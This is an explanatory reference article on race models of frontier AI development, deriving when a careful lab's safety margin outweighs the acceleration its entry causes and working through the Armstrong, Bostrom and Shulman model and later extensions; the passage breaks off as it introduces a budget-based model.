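# Can a careful AI lab's safety margin outweigh the race it speeds up? Break-even models

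## The break-even question in simple arithmetic

A frontier lab trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run such labs. Some leaders of frontier labs think the technology could end in disaster. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have each put the chance at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay from August 2026.

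Anthropic argues that it should build advanced AI despite the risks because others would build it anyway. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, calls this "a calculated bet" that it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company run this way could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. Critics reply that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race towards superintelligence too.

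By entering the field, a careful lab may both take the lead from a careless one and speed up every lab, including itself. Whether its entry lowers the danger depends on the size of each effect, and a few lines of algebra show how they trade off.

### The accounting condition

The following derivation and its numbers are this reference's own, not a published result. The catastrophe probability is the chance that developing advanced AI ends in disaster for everyone, including the developers. A careful lab is a developer that would accept a lower catastrophe probability than its rivals would if it built the decisive system, the one whose safety determines whether the disaster happens. We assume for now that exactly one lab builds that system.

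If the careful lab stays out, the catastrophe probability is R.

If the careful lab enters, every lab has less time or works under more pressure. This raises each lab's probability of catastrophe by a, the acceleration risk. If a rival wins, its risk is now R + a.

The careful lab builds the decisive system in the rival's place with probability w, the displacement probability. In that case, the safety margin, m, lowers the risk to R + a − m. The margin is the catastrophe probability if the displaced rival leads minus the catastrophe probability if the careful lab leads, in percentage points.

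Weight the two outcomes by their chances and add them:

(1 − w)(R + a) + w(R + a − m) = R + a − wm

Entry lowers the total only if wm is larger than a, or

m > a/w

The break-even margin is a/w. We divide by w because speeding up the race does harm whoever wins, but the safety margin helps only if the careful lab wins.

Suppose entry brings the decisive system forward by 3 months, each lost month adds 1 percentage point of risk (a round number chosen for ease), and the careful lab has a 25% chance of displacing the rival. Then a is 3 points and the break-even margin is 3/0.25, or 12 points. With R at 50%, the rival's risk after entry is 53%, and the careful lab's risk must be 41% to keep the overall risk at 50%. With R at 10%, the rival's risk is 13%, and the careful lab's must be 1%.

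The condition also sets a minimum for w. A careful lab can at best remove all the risk, which makes m equal to R + a, so the condition becomes w > a/(R + a). If w is below that value, no margin is large enough, because even a flawless lab wins too rarely to offset the risk it adds by speeding up the race.

| Baseline risk R | Rival's risk after entry | Highest break-even risk for the careful lab | Lowest w at which any margin can suffice |
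|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 41% | 5.7% |
| 25% | 28% | 16% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 13% | 1% | 23.1% |
| 5% | 8% | none | 37.5% |

*Calculated for this reference, with a = 3 points throughout and w = 25% in the third column.*

On these figures, an optimist about AI should be harder than a pessimist to persuade that the careful lab ought to enter. This odd result comes from assuming that each lost month adds one point of risk at every level of R. If the danger is small, a lost month probably adds less. If the added risk shrinks in proportion to R, three lost months add 0.6 points when R is 10%, and the careful lab needs to get the risk from 10.6% down to 8.2%. That is the same cut of about 23% in the rival's risk that the pessimist's figures require. So before using the table's lower rows, an optimist has to decide whether a lost month adds less risk when R is low.

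When the months are lost also matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a lab that sped the field up in 2023 did much less harm per month lost than one that does so today.

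The formula does not yet include one benefit of entry, which is that a careful lab may make other labs safer. Amodei's case rests less on winning than on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a careful lab publishes its safety methods, attracts staff and customers by its conduct, and so pushes other labs to copy it. He says explicitly that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. If copying lowers every lab's risk by b, the condition becomes m > (a − b)/w. In the worked example, setting b to one point cuts the break-even margin from 12 points to 8. If b exceeds a, entry lowers the risk even if the careful lab never wins. thezvi objects that the standard being copied is itself "woefully inadequate", which amounts to claiming that b is small while a is not.

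The condition counts only catastrophe. Amodei also wants cures to arrive sooner and authoritarian states not to reach powerful AI first, and someone who gives weight to those goals could favour entry at a margin below a/w.

### Which rival does the careful lab displace?

The margin in the formula is measured against whichever lab would otherwise have won, which is not necessarily the most reckless company in the field. A careful lab may well take most of its chances of winning from the competitor that resembles it most, since the two compete for the same researchers and customers.

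Suppose that after the careful lab enters, its risk is 40% and its two rivals' risks are 45% and 70%. Of its 25% chance of winning, 20 points come from the 45% lab and 5 from the 70% lab. Its safety margin is therefore 5 points for four fifths of that chance and 30 points for the remaining fifth, an average of 10. That is below the 12 points required, even though the margin over the worse rival alone is well above it. Entry removes 2.5 points of risk and adds 3 by speeding up the race, so the careful lab raises the overall risk by half a point despite being safer than both rivals.

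### Adding a competitor and replacing one

A careful team can reach the frontier by taking the place of another team or by entering as an extra competitor. To take another team's place, it might win control of an existing lab, or found the company that a less careful team was about to found with the same investors' money. The number of competitors then stays the same, so the team may speed up the race very little, and almost any positive safety margin lowers the risk. For example, a lab with a margin of 2 points and a 25% chance of winning lowers the risk by half a point if it replaces a rival without speeding up the race. If the same lab is an extra competitor and shortens the race by three months, with each lost month adding a point of risk, it raises the risk by a net 2.5 points.

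Economic models give some reason to expect that adding a lab raises the risk of catastrophe. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The paper finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of doom. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that more labs make each lab race harder, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given level of effort does not depend on the number of labs. (Hazard is the rate per month at which catastrophe strikes, given that it has not struck yet.) If each lab instead brings a fixed hazard of its own, labs may each slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

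In Gan's model, unlike the arithmetic above, a catastrophe can begin at any lab, whether or not that lab is winning. A careful newcomer that pulls ahead does not remove the danger at the labs behind it, and it adds another lab where a catastrophe could begin. If losing labs are also dangerous, *a* should include that extra risk, and less of the margin should count.

These results concern the number of firms, and a newcomer's caution can change them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* has three authors, two of whom work at UChicago Harris. A research summary by the school (2026) explains that when one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down in response. The acceleration cost would then be negative, and entry would help even without a safety margin. This depends on the commitment being convincing, because a rival who doubts it has no reason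 to slow down.

Whether an actual company added a competitor to the race or replaced one depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. Defenders of entry tend to say the field was already crowded and one more competitor changed little. Opponents tend to answer that only two or three labs are ever close to the front, so each one matters.

### Speed buys the win and the acceleration together

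The formula treats a and w as independent, but a lab cannot set them separately. Most of what raises its chance of winning, such as better models, earlier releases, and more money for computing power, also makes its rivals hurry. Amodei concedes this in his November essay, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

A lab can therefore pass the break-even test and still be going too fast. Suppose a lab has a margin of 16 points and a w of 25%, and the acceleration it causes (a) adds 3 points of risk. Its entry lowers the risk by 1 point overall. If it then pushes harder, raising w to 35% and a to 5 points, the break-even margin becomes about 14.3. The lab still passes, but the benefit shrinks to 0.6 points, because the extra push adds 2 points of risk and removes only 1.6. This calculation also assumes that pushing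 harder doesn't reduce the margin. If the margin falls from 16 points to 14, the lab's presence raises the risk by 0.1 points.

There is reason to fear that the lab's safety margin would shrink. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, and that delaying a model for more testing can reduce a firm's market share. A lab short of w could make up the shortfall by cutting its safety work.

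*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post that grew out of work with Nuño Sempere, gives an older inequality for this trade-off between safety and winning. It models two developers that divide their resources between safety and capability. A developer should move resources towards capability only while the proportional fall in its chance of building a safe system, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is smaller than the proportional loss of value if the rival wins. A developer that does not mind which of them succeeds, as long as the system is safe, should always move resources towards safety if its rival is more cautious than it is.

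The post's first answer for the reckless rival was wrong, and its author accepted a commenter's correction. The corrected answer assumes that the developer could match the rival's allocation exactly, which would give it even odds of winning and make it just as dangerous. It also assumes that the developer's odds and safety both change linearly as it approaches that allocation. Under these assumptions, the developer should trade safety for speed only until its chance of winning reaches one quarter. This stopping point doesn't depend on how reckless the rival is. The post's model holds the rival's own safety constant, so it leaves out the harm from accelerating the race. If that harm is included, the developer should stop sooner.

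### What the arithmetic takes as given

All four quantities in R + a − wm are inputs, so the formula allows combinations that self-interested rivals would never produce. An equilibrium model is an attempt to derive these quantities from what the competitors want. The modeler looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a simple case in which two players each choose to build or pause. Losing the race is as bad as winning it is good, and the catastrophe probability is the same whoever builds. If the other player builds, building is better, because pausing lets the other player win without reducing the danger. If the other player pauses, building is better only when the catastrophe probability is low enough. For a player who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning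 is good, the threshold is 10%. Below that threshold, the only equilibrium is for both to build. Above it, there are two equilibria, one where both build and one where both pause. The model takes the catastrophe probability as an input, and the players choose only whether to build.

Other models leave different choices open. In the best-known one, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team chooses its level of safety, while the number of teams and their enmity (how bad each thinks a rival's safe success is) stay fixed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates this model. *To regulate or not* (2019) has developers choose between a safe process and a faster, cheaper, unsafe one, although a disaster harms only those who cut corners. Gan's labs choose what share of their computing power goes into capability research, while safety effort and the number of labs stay fixed.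 In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every date, while safety research advances at a rate that neither controls. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the choice is when to deploy.

In models where labs choose their own safety or speed, R is a result of those choices, and the acceleration cost is how much a newcomer changes the other labs' choices. The chance of winning likewise follows from how fast each lab chooses to go. The safety margin is harder to derive this way, because identical labs in identical positions have no reason to choose differently. A careful lab appears in such a model only if the modeler gives one lab different skills, aims or constraints from the rest.

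## The static race: number of teams, enmity and skill

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out a race model that several later models build on. In this model, all the teams want the same things and none is careful or careless by nature, so the corner-cutting comes from the competition itself.

### The rules

In the static race, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI works without disaster if the team wins. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so safety precautions slow a team down.

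The upper limit of capability, μ, determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Taking every precaution lowers a team's score by one unit. If μ is 1, the best possible team taking every precaution can only tie with the worst possible team taking none. If μ is 4, the same careful team beats any rival from the bottom three quarters of the capability range, even one taking no precautions.

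A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* explains that at e = 0.4, a team regards a rival's safe success as 40% as bad as a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) extend the model to rival states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and give two reasons why enmity might be high. The two sides may already be enemies, or the loser may have a lot to lose. They presume that the United States would have taken less risk over the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany.

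A team that dreads disaster has a low e even towards a rival it detests, because e measures the loss from a rival's win as a share of the loss from disaster. The player in the earlier build-or-pause example valued winning at 1, losing at −1 and catastrophe at −9. Compared with winning, that player loses 2 units if the rival wins safely and 10 in a catastrophe, so e is 0.2.

### When no team knows how good it is

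In the first version of the race, teams choose s without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to AI researchers' real position, since researchers know their resources but not how hard the problem is or which approach will solve it. Every team faces the same choice, so we can look for an equilibrium in which all pick the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

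If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, the result changes only when its capability was less than ε below the best rival's. With capabilities drawn from a range of width μ, the probability of this is ε/μ, whatever the rival's capability.

Winning is worth s to the team, and letting a rival win is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the cut brings an expected gain of

ε × es/μ

The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected loss is

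ε × 1/n

At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so

es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

with a ceiling of 1. All teams choose this level, so the catastrophe probability is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

The number of teams affects a team's expected loss from cutting safety but not its gain, which for a small cut depends on e, s and μ. A team with many rivals seldom wins, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own recklessness. When e and μ are both 1, the probability of catastrophe is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers these probabilities to 0%, 33% and 60%.

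Teams and enmity enter the formula only as a product. A third team joining two others therefore does the same damage as a 50% rise in everyone's enmity. It would do no damage if its arrival somehow reduced e from 1 to two thirds across the field. (An agreement to share the winnings works in this way, by lowering e.)

This reference's own conversion puts the model's figures into the terms of the break-even formula. With e and μ at 1, the third team raises the catastrophe probability from 50% to 66.7%, so the acceleration cost a is 16.7 points. If the newcomer wins a third of the time, the break-even margin is 50 points, so its own risk must be at most 16.7% when its rivals' risk is 66.7%. With e at 0.5, the third team adds 33.3 points and the break-even margin is 100 points. The rivals' risk after entry is only 33.3%, so no lab could be careful enough to break even.

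In general, a/w equals μ/(en), where n is the number of teams before entry. This is also the field's safety level before the newcomer arrived, so the safer the field was, the harder it is to justify joining it. The formula also gives some support to defenders of entry who say the field was already crowded. With e and μ at 1, the third team adds 16.7 percentage points of risk, the fourth 8.3 and the eleventh only 0.9. But the eleventh adds so little because ten teams have already brought the risk to 90%.

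These calculations are too favorable to the newcomer. Safety lowers a lab's score, so a lab that kept much higher safety than its rivals would win less than an equal share of races, and its rivals might respond to it differently.

### When teams know where they stand

In the second version each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)^(n−1). Cutting safety by ε costs it ε times that probability. The gain is again es times the extra chance of winning, which is now

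ε × (n − 1)x^(n−2) / ((1 − s′)μ^(n−1))

Here s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. It matters because stronger teams spend part of their advantage on precautions, which bunches the scores together, and a small cut then overtakes more rivals. When the gain equals the loss,

es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′)

Try a safety level proportional to capability, s = kx. The condition becomes ek(n − 1) = 1 − k, so k = 1/(en − e + 1) and

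s = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a ceiling of 1. The most capable team always wins, and the best of n random capabilities averages nμ/(n + 1). As long as μ is below en − e + 1, the catastrophe probability is therefore

1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

Above that point the strongest teams take every precaution, and the probability is (en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)μ^n).

In the third version every team knows every capability, and only the top two matter. Call the gap between them Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must drop its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can afford the highest safety at which overtaking does not pay:

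s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e

With enmity (e) at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader picks a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up could draw level by cutting its safety level to 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because winning at 0.2 is worth 0.2 to it and so is the leader's win at 0.4.

The gap averages μ/(n + 1), so the catastrophe probability is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is larger, some leaders reach full safety, and the probability is higher by (μ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n) because a wider gap can't make them any safer.

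| Enmity e | Capability range μ | Teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | nothing | 50.0% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 1 | their own capability | 66.7% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 1 | every capability | 66.7% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 1 | nothing | 0% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | their own capability | 55.6% | 62.5% | 72.2% |
| 0.5 | 1 | every capability | 41.7% | 53.1% | 67.2% |
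| 0.5 | 4 | nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | their own capability | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | every capability | 12.0% | 17.2% | 26.5% |

*Catastrophe probabilities, calculated for this reference from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

When capabilities are public, the harm a newcomer does depends on its position in the race. If e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.4 ahead of its nearest rival, the leader runs a 20% risk. A newcomer with the usual preferences that enters 0.1 behind the leader raises that risk to 80%. Entering 0.1 ahead of the old leader has the same effect, because the newcomer then leads by only 0.1. A newcomer that enters behind the runner-up changes nothing. The total number of labs is therefore a poor guide to risk in this version, and critics of entry are right to look at how many are close to the front.

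### An extra team can lower the risk

The one exception in the table is the row with e at 0.5, μ at 4 and private knowledge, where five teams are slightly safer than two, with a 4.0% risk of disaster against 4.7%. Armstrong and colleagues explain in a footnote that only weak teams take risks in this version, and that a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

That is only part of the reason, because a larger field also makes stronger teams cut corners. With two teams, those with a capability below 1.5 take risks, and with five teams the threshold rises to 3. A risk-taker wins only if every team is below the threshold, which happens 14.1% of the time with two teams and 23.7% with five. The winner therefore cuts corners more often in the larger field, but less severely, because the best of five weak teams tends to be close to the threshold, where precautions are nearly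 complete. When the winner does cut corners, its average risk is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. Multiplying these risks by how often a risk-taker wins gives the 4.7% and the 4.0%.

Adding teams lowers the risk only up to four, where it is just under 3.1%. With six teams it is 6.4%. For these parameter values, a third team has a negative acceleration cost, so its entry would reduce the risk even if it were no safer than the others. But the reduction is only about 1.6 percentage points, and the risk was already low because skill matters so much in this race.

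### Why knowing more usually makes the race worse

In every block of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they are. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, because learning the truth makes teams more dangerous.

Much of the harm from teams knowing their own capability comes from the bunching of scores. With two teams and e and μ at 1, each team that knows its capability chooses a safety level of half that capability. This squeezes the scores into half the original range, so a small cut in safety moves a team past twice as many possible rivals. As a result, the winner's safety averages one third, below the one half that uninformed teams choose. If we left this effect out of the balance above, the winner's safety would average two thirds.

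With public knowledge, the danger comes from close finishes, because a leader with a rival just behind cannot take precautions without losing the lead. One strong runner-up is enough to cause this. With private knowledge, a dangerous outcome requires all n teams to be weak, since a single strong team would win and take precautions. As the capability range μ grows, the risk therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/μ with public knowledge and to 1/μ^n with private knowledge.

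The order flips when skill matters less and enmity is moderate. With e at 0.5, two teams are safer with public knowledge at μ = 1 (41.7% against 55.6%) and safer with private knowledge at μ = 4 (4.7% against 12.0%). The switch comes at about μ = 1.67. For two teams and μ of at least 1 + e, the 2013 formulas make public knowledge the more dangerous when

μ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e)

Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with a cube in place of the first square, which looks like a misprint.

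### When a small lead does not settle the race

In the 2013 model the better score always wins, however slim the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this rule with a probability. In their two-state race, a state whose score is ahead by L wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−dL))

where d is the decisiveness of the race. (They write it as m, the letter used here for the safety margin.) At d = 5 a lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time, at d = 10 it wins 73%, and at d = 50 more than 99%. As d grows without limit, their race turns into the 2013 one.

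When decisiveness is lower, the weaker and more reckless side wins more often, which adds danger. But cutting corners also improves a side's chance of winning by less, so both sides do less of it, and as d approaches zero they take every precaution. This second effect is especially strong when capabilities are public, because the worst corner-cutting then happens between close rivals who expect a tiny lead to decide the race.

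This changes the result about information. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when d is above 6 and safer when d is below 6. Knowing nothing remains at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. The threshold of 6 is specific to this example and shouldn't be applied to AI. At the same μ and enmity, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49.5% with either public or private knowledge, so the extra danger of public knowledge must fade again when d becomes very large.

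Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify, but suggest judging it by how sure the competitors are about the remaining steps. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing key results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident and spending rose sharply. The United States later went ahead with the first test despite Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. By that standard, a lab that thinks its next system will be a bigger version of the last is in a decisive race.

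Their historical evidence for the effects of information is weaker, because it consists of four hand-picked cases, which can illustrate the mechanism but can't test it. They match one case to each combination of public or private knowledge with a small or large gap. The American missile build-up of the late 1950s, for example, represents a state that wrongly believed it was far behind. By 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. But the risk there came from building a lot of missiles, while the model is about skipping precautions on a new technology.

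Low decisiveness makes it easier for a careful lab to break even. Suppose the lab has the same capability as its only rival and chooses a safety level 0.3 higher. If the better score always wins, its chance of winning is zero. At d = 5 it wins 18% of the time, and at d = 2 it wins 35%. Teams also tend to cut fewer corners in less decisive races, so a newcomer has less corner-cutting to make worse.

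### When the loser is dangerous too

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Overall safety becomes a weighted average, γ times the winner's safety plus (1 − γ) times the loser's, with γ between 0.5 and 1. Both sides then put less effort into safety, because each bears the full slowdown from its own precautions, while part of the benefit goes to the other side if that side wins. The loser also tends to be the less capable side, which is often the more reckless one, and its recklessness now lowers overall safety.

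Suppose two teams know nothing about their capabilities and the team with the better score always wins. With μ = 1, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of catastrophe from 50% to 75% if e = 1, and from 0% to 25% if e = 0.5. These figures were calculated for this report from the published formula. Enmity also does more harm when the loser's safety counts and the race is decisive, and the danger can then peak while enmity is still low.

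A careful lab that replaces a careless one can reduce risk more if the loser's safety counts as well as the winner's. Suppose it is 20 points safer than the lab it replaces, wins a quarter of the time and leaves the other competitor's behavior unchanged. It removes 5 points of risk if only the winner's safety matters, and 10 if the winner's and loser's count equally, because its precautions then help even when it loses.

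The same formula is poorly suited to estimating the effect of adding a lab. Its weights must sum to one, so in any extension to more teams, a new lab's risk would replace part of the existing risk instead of adding to it. If every frontier lab can cause a catastrophe by itself, as in Gan's model, each extra lab adds a hazard that this weighted average leaves out.

### One choice, no clock and identical teams

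The abstract of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), the journal version of *Racing to the precipice*, makes the policy lessons conditional on the results persisting in more realistic models. Four further simplifications matter for anyone using this model to estimate the harm from speeding up the race.

In the static model, each team chooses its safety level once, without seeing what the others chose. Armstrong and colleagues describe the equilibrium as the end of a process in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to its rivals' last cut. But teams can also restrain one another if they can see what their rivals are doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms adjust their speed continually, and the threat of an all-out race later can keep them slow now. Hiding capabilities makes that restraint harder to sustain, which is close to the opposite of what the 2013 paper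 concluded about secrecy. The static results are therefore a weak basis for advising labs to conceal their progress. They also omit any harm a newcomer does by upsetting an understanding between the existing labs, and any good it does by making one possible.

The model also leaves out calendar time. A third team makes every team less careful, but it does not make AI arrive sooner or reduce the time available for safety research. The acceleration cost in the table therefore includes only the harm from corner-cutting, and the harm from lost time is additional. We can still roughly interpret μ in months. If full precautions would delay a team by a year, then μ = 1 means that skill alone can put one team at most a year ahead of another. Labs whose skills could separate them by only a few months would have a much lower μ, where the risk in the model is highest.

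The teams also differ only in capability, which is assigned at random. They share the same enmity and view of disaster, and each knows exactly how much risk it is taking, so any difference in safety between them comes from skill or from a lead. With two teams, private knowledge and enmity (e) at 1, a team of capability 0.8 runs a 60% risk and a team of capability 0.4 would run 80%. This supports one half of the argument for a careful lab at the front, that a lead makes room for caution. The model leaves out the other half, that some labs would use that room better than others.

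Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how bad they consider a disaster. In their model, the more worried state chooses less safety against an unworried rival than against one that shares its fears. A lab's caution when it faces no careless competitor may therefore overstate the safety margin it would keep in a real race.

The side that is behind can also be the one that takes the risk. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two unequal states that each choose between pausing, which is perfectly safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Under some conditions the front-runner pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. When the two are nearly level, both usually race unless they consider catastrophe bad enough. Roussel and colleagues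 present it as an advance that their model allows a catastrophe to be worse than winning is good. On the 2013 scale, however, this is the same as lower enmity: if a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, then e is W/(1 + C). The model does add unequal starting points and an all-or-nothing choice.

Whether laggards behave this way also depends on enmity. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of rival states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable holds off using a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a dynamic model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A careful lab that pulls ahead of a bitter rival may therefore make that rival more reckless, which would offset part of the careful lab's safety margin.

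Finally, the teams in these models don't choose whether to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model, noting that most states have never tried to build nuclear weapons. We can therefore use these models to compare a race of two with a race of three, but not to determine whether a careful lab adds a competitor or replaces one.

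## When a cautious competitor enters

The static race has no careful lab, because all the teams have the same preferences. We can add one by giving a newcomer a safety level that it keeps whatever its rivals do. The calculations in the next three subsections are our own extension of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, not published results.

### A newcomer that never cuts corners

Two incumbents are racing when a third team joins. All three draw their capabilities at random between 0 and μ, and no team knows any of the draws, including its own. Enmity is 1, so an incumbent thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The newcomer has committed to a safety level S, and the incumbents know and believe this. Each incumbent then chooses its own safety level, s.

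Extra caution puts the newcomer's score S − s below where it would otherwise be relative to the incumbents. It wins only if its capability beats both of theirs by more than that. Averaging over all the capabilities it might have gives a chance of winning of

w = (1 − (S − s)/μ)³/3

If S − s is μ or more, the newcomer never wins.

The incumbents face the same balance as before. Cutting safety by ε still raises an incumbent's chance of winning by ε/μ. The other incumbent's score lies in the same range as its own, so the best rival score is always one that it could just beat. The cost of the cut is ε times the chance that it would have won anyway, which is now (1 − w)/2. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

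s = μ(1 − w)/2

with a ceiling of 1. Each equation needs the answer to the other, so we solve them together. For a flawless newcomer (S = 1) and μ = 1.5, s comes out at 0.64 and w at 14.6%. A disaster requires an incumbent to win, which happens 85.4% of the time, and its system to fail, which happens 36.0% of the time. The total risk is 30.7%, and it was 25% before the flawless team arrived.

| Capability range μ | Two incumbents | Flawless newcomer, incumbents don't react | Flawless newcomer, incumbents react | Ordinary third team |
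|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 47.9% | 49.9% | 66.7% |
| 1.5 | 25.0% | 20.2% | 30.7% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 17.8% | 33.3% |

*Catastrophe probabilities, calculated for this reference, with enmity at 1 and no team knowing its capability.*

The harm comes from the incumbents' reaction. An incumbent holds back from cutting corners because it might win and then suffer the disaster it caused. The newcomer makes the incumbent less likely to win, so the incumbent has less to lose from recklessness but still gains as much from a small cut in safety. In the starkest case, shown in the last row, two incumbents take no risk until a perfectly safe competitor enters, and then they start cutting corners.

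The newcomer is still much better than an ordinary third team, which would double the risk at μ = 1.5. But someone deciding whether to found a careful lab has to compare it with adding no lab at all, and the benefit over that is close to zero.

### Why the benefit is so small

In the break-even formula, a is the extra risk each incumbent now runs. The equation for s gives a = μw/2, so the break-even margin a/w is μ/2, the same as for an ordinary third team. The earlier arithmetic left out how rarely a team with this margin wins. Such a team gives up half the capability range and wins only one race in 24.

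At μ = 1, the newcomer breaks even when its own risk is 1/48, which is half its chance of winning. To lower the total risk, it must keep its own below about 2%, while its rivals run a risk of about 52%. Once μ is above 48/47, or about 1.02, even a newcomer with zero risk raises the total.

Choosing a different S doesn't help much, because a more cautious newcomer removes more risk when it wins but wins less often. Over all values of S and μ, the newcomer can lower the total risk by at most about a fifth of a percentage point. With three to ten incumbents, the limit is still under half a percentage point.

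The newcomer's skill can change this result. Suppose μ is 1 and, for example, full precautions take a year. If the flawless newcomer has a six-month head start, the total risk falls from 50% to 47.3%. With a full year's head start, it falls to 28.9%, because the newcomer then wins 60% of the time. The incumbents become more reckless in both cases, and in the second each runs a 73% risk. So a careful lab can reduce the risk a lot in this race, but only if its lead is long enough to cover the time its precautions take.

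Lower enmity between all the teams softens the reaction, provided we compare races that were equally dangerous to begin with. Take three races that each start with a risk of 33.3% and add a flawless newcomer:

| Enmity e | Capability range μ | Incumbents don't react | Incumbents react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 28.6% | 36.2% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 31.9% | 30.6% |

*Calculated for this reference, from a starting risk of 33.3% in every row.*

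In the last row, the incumbents become slightly safer when the newcomer arrives, because they don't much mind losing to a rival and would rather lose to one whose system is sure to work. If we lower enmity to 0.5 but keep μ at 1, the two incumbents take every precaution on their own, and adding a flawless newcomer raises the risk from zero to 12.0%.

### Joining the race and changing a team already in it

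Read from right to left, the table of flawless newcomers also shows what happens when an existing team becomes flawless. Suppose three ordinary teams are racing with μ at 1, and one of them commits to full safety. Its two rivals respond by raising their own safety from 33% to 48%, and the risk falls from 66.7% to 49.9%. The result is the same race we get by adding a flawless team to two ordinary ones. The risk is much lower than with three ordinary teams, but no lower than with two.

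Replacing one of only two teams with a flawless one does even more good. It cuts the risk from 50% to 12.2% when μ is 1, and from 25% to 5.5% when μ is 1.5. In the first case, the remaining incumbent raises its safety from 50% to 82%. It now wins two thirds of the time, so it has more to lose from a disaster. It also gains less by cutting corners, because the careful team is sometimes so far behind that the incumbent would win anyway.

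The first section's arithmetic is based on the assumption that replacing one lab with another doesn't change how the other labs behave. In this model, a cautious lab makes the others safer if it replaces a competitor and more dangerous if it is an additional one. So whether a company like Anthropic took another lab's place matters far more in this model than how careful it is.

### Speed and safety from one budget

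Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues base their model on money instead of skill. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival.

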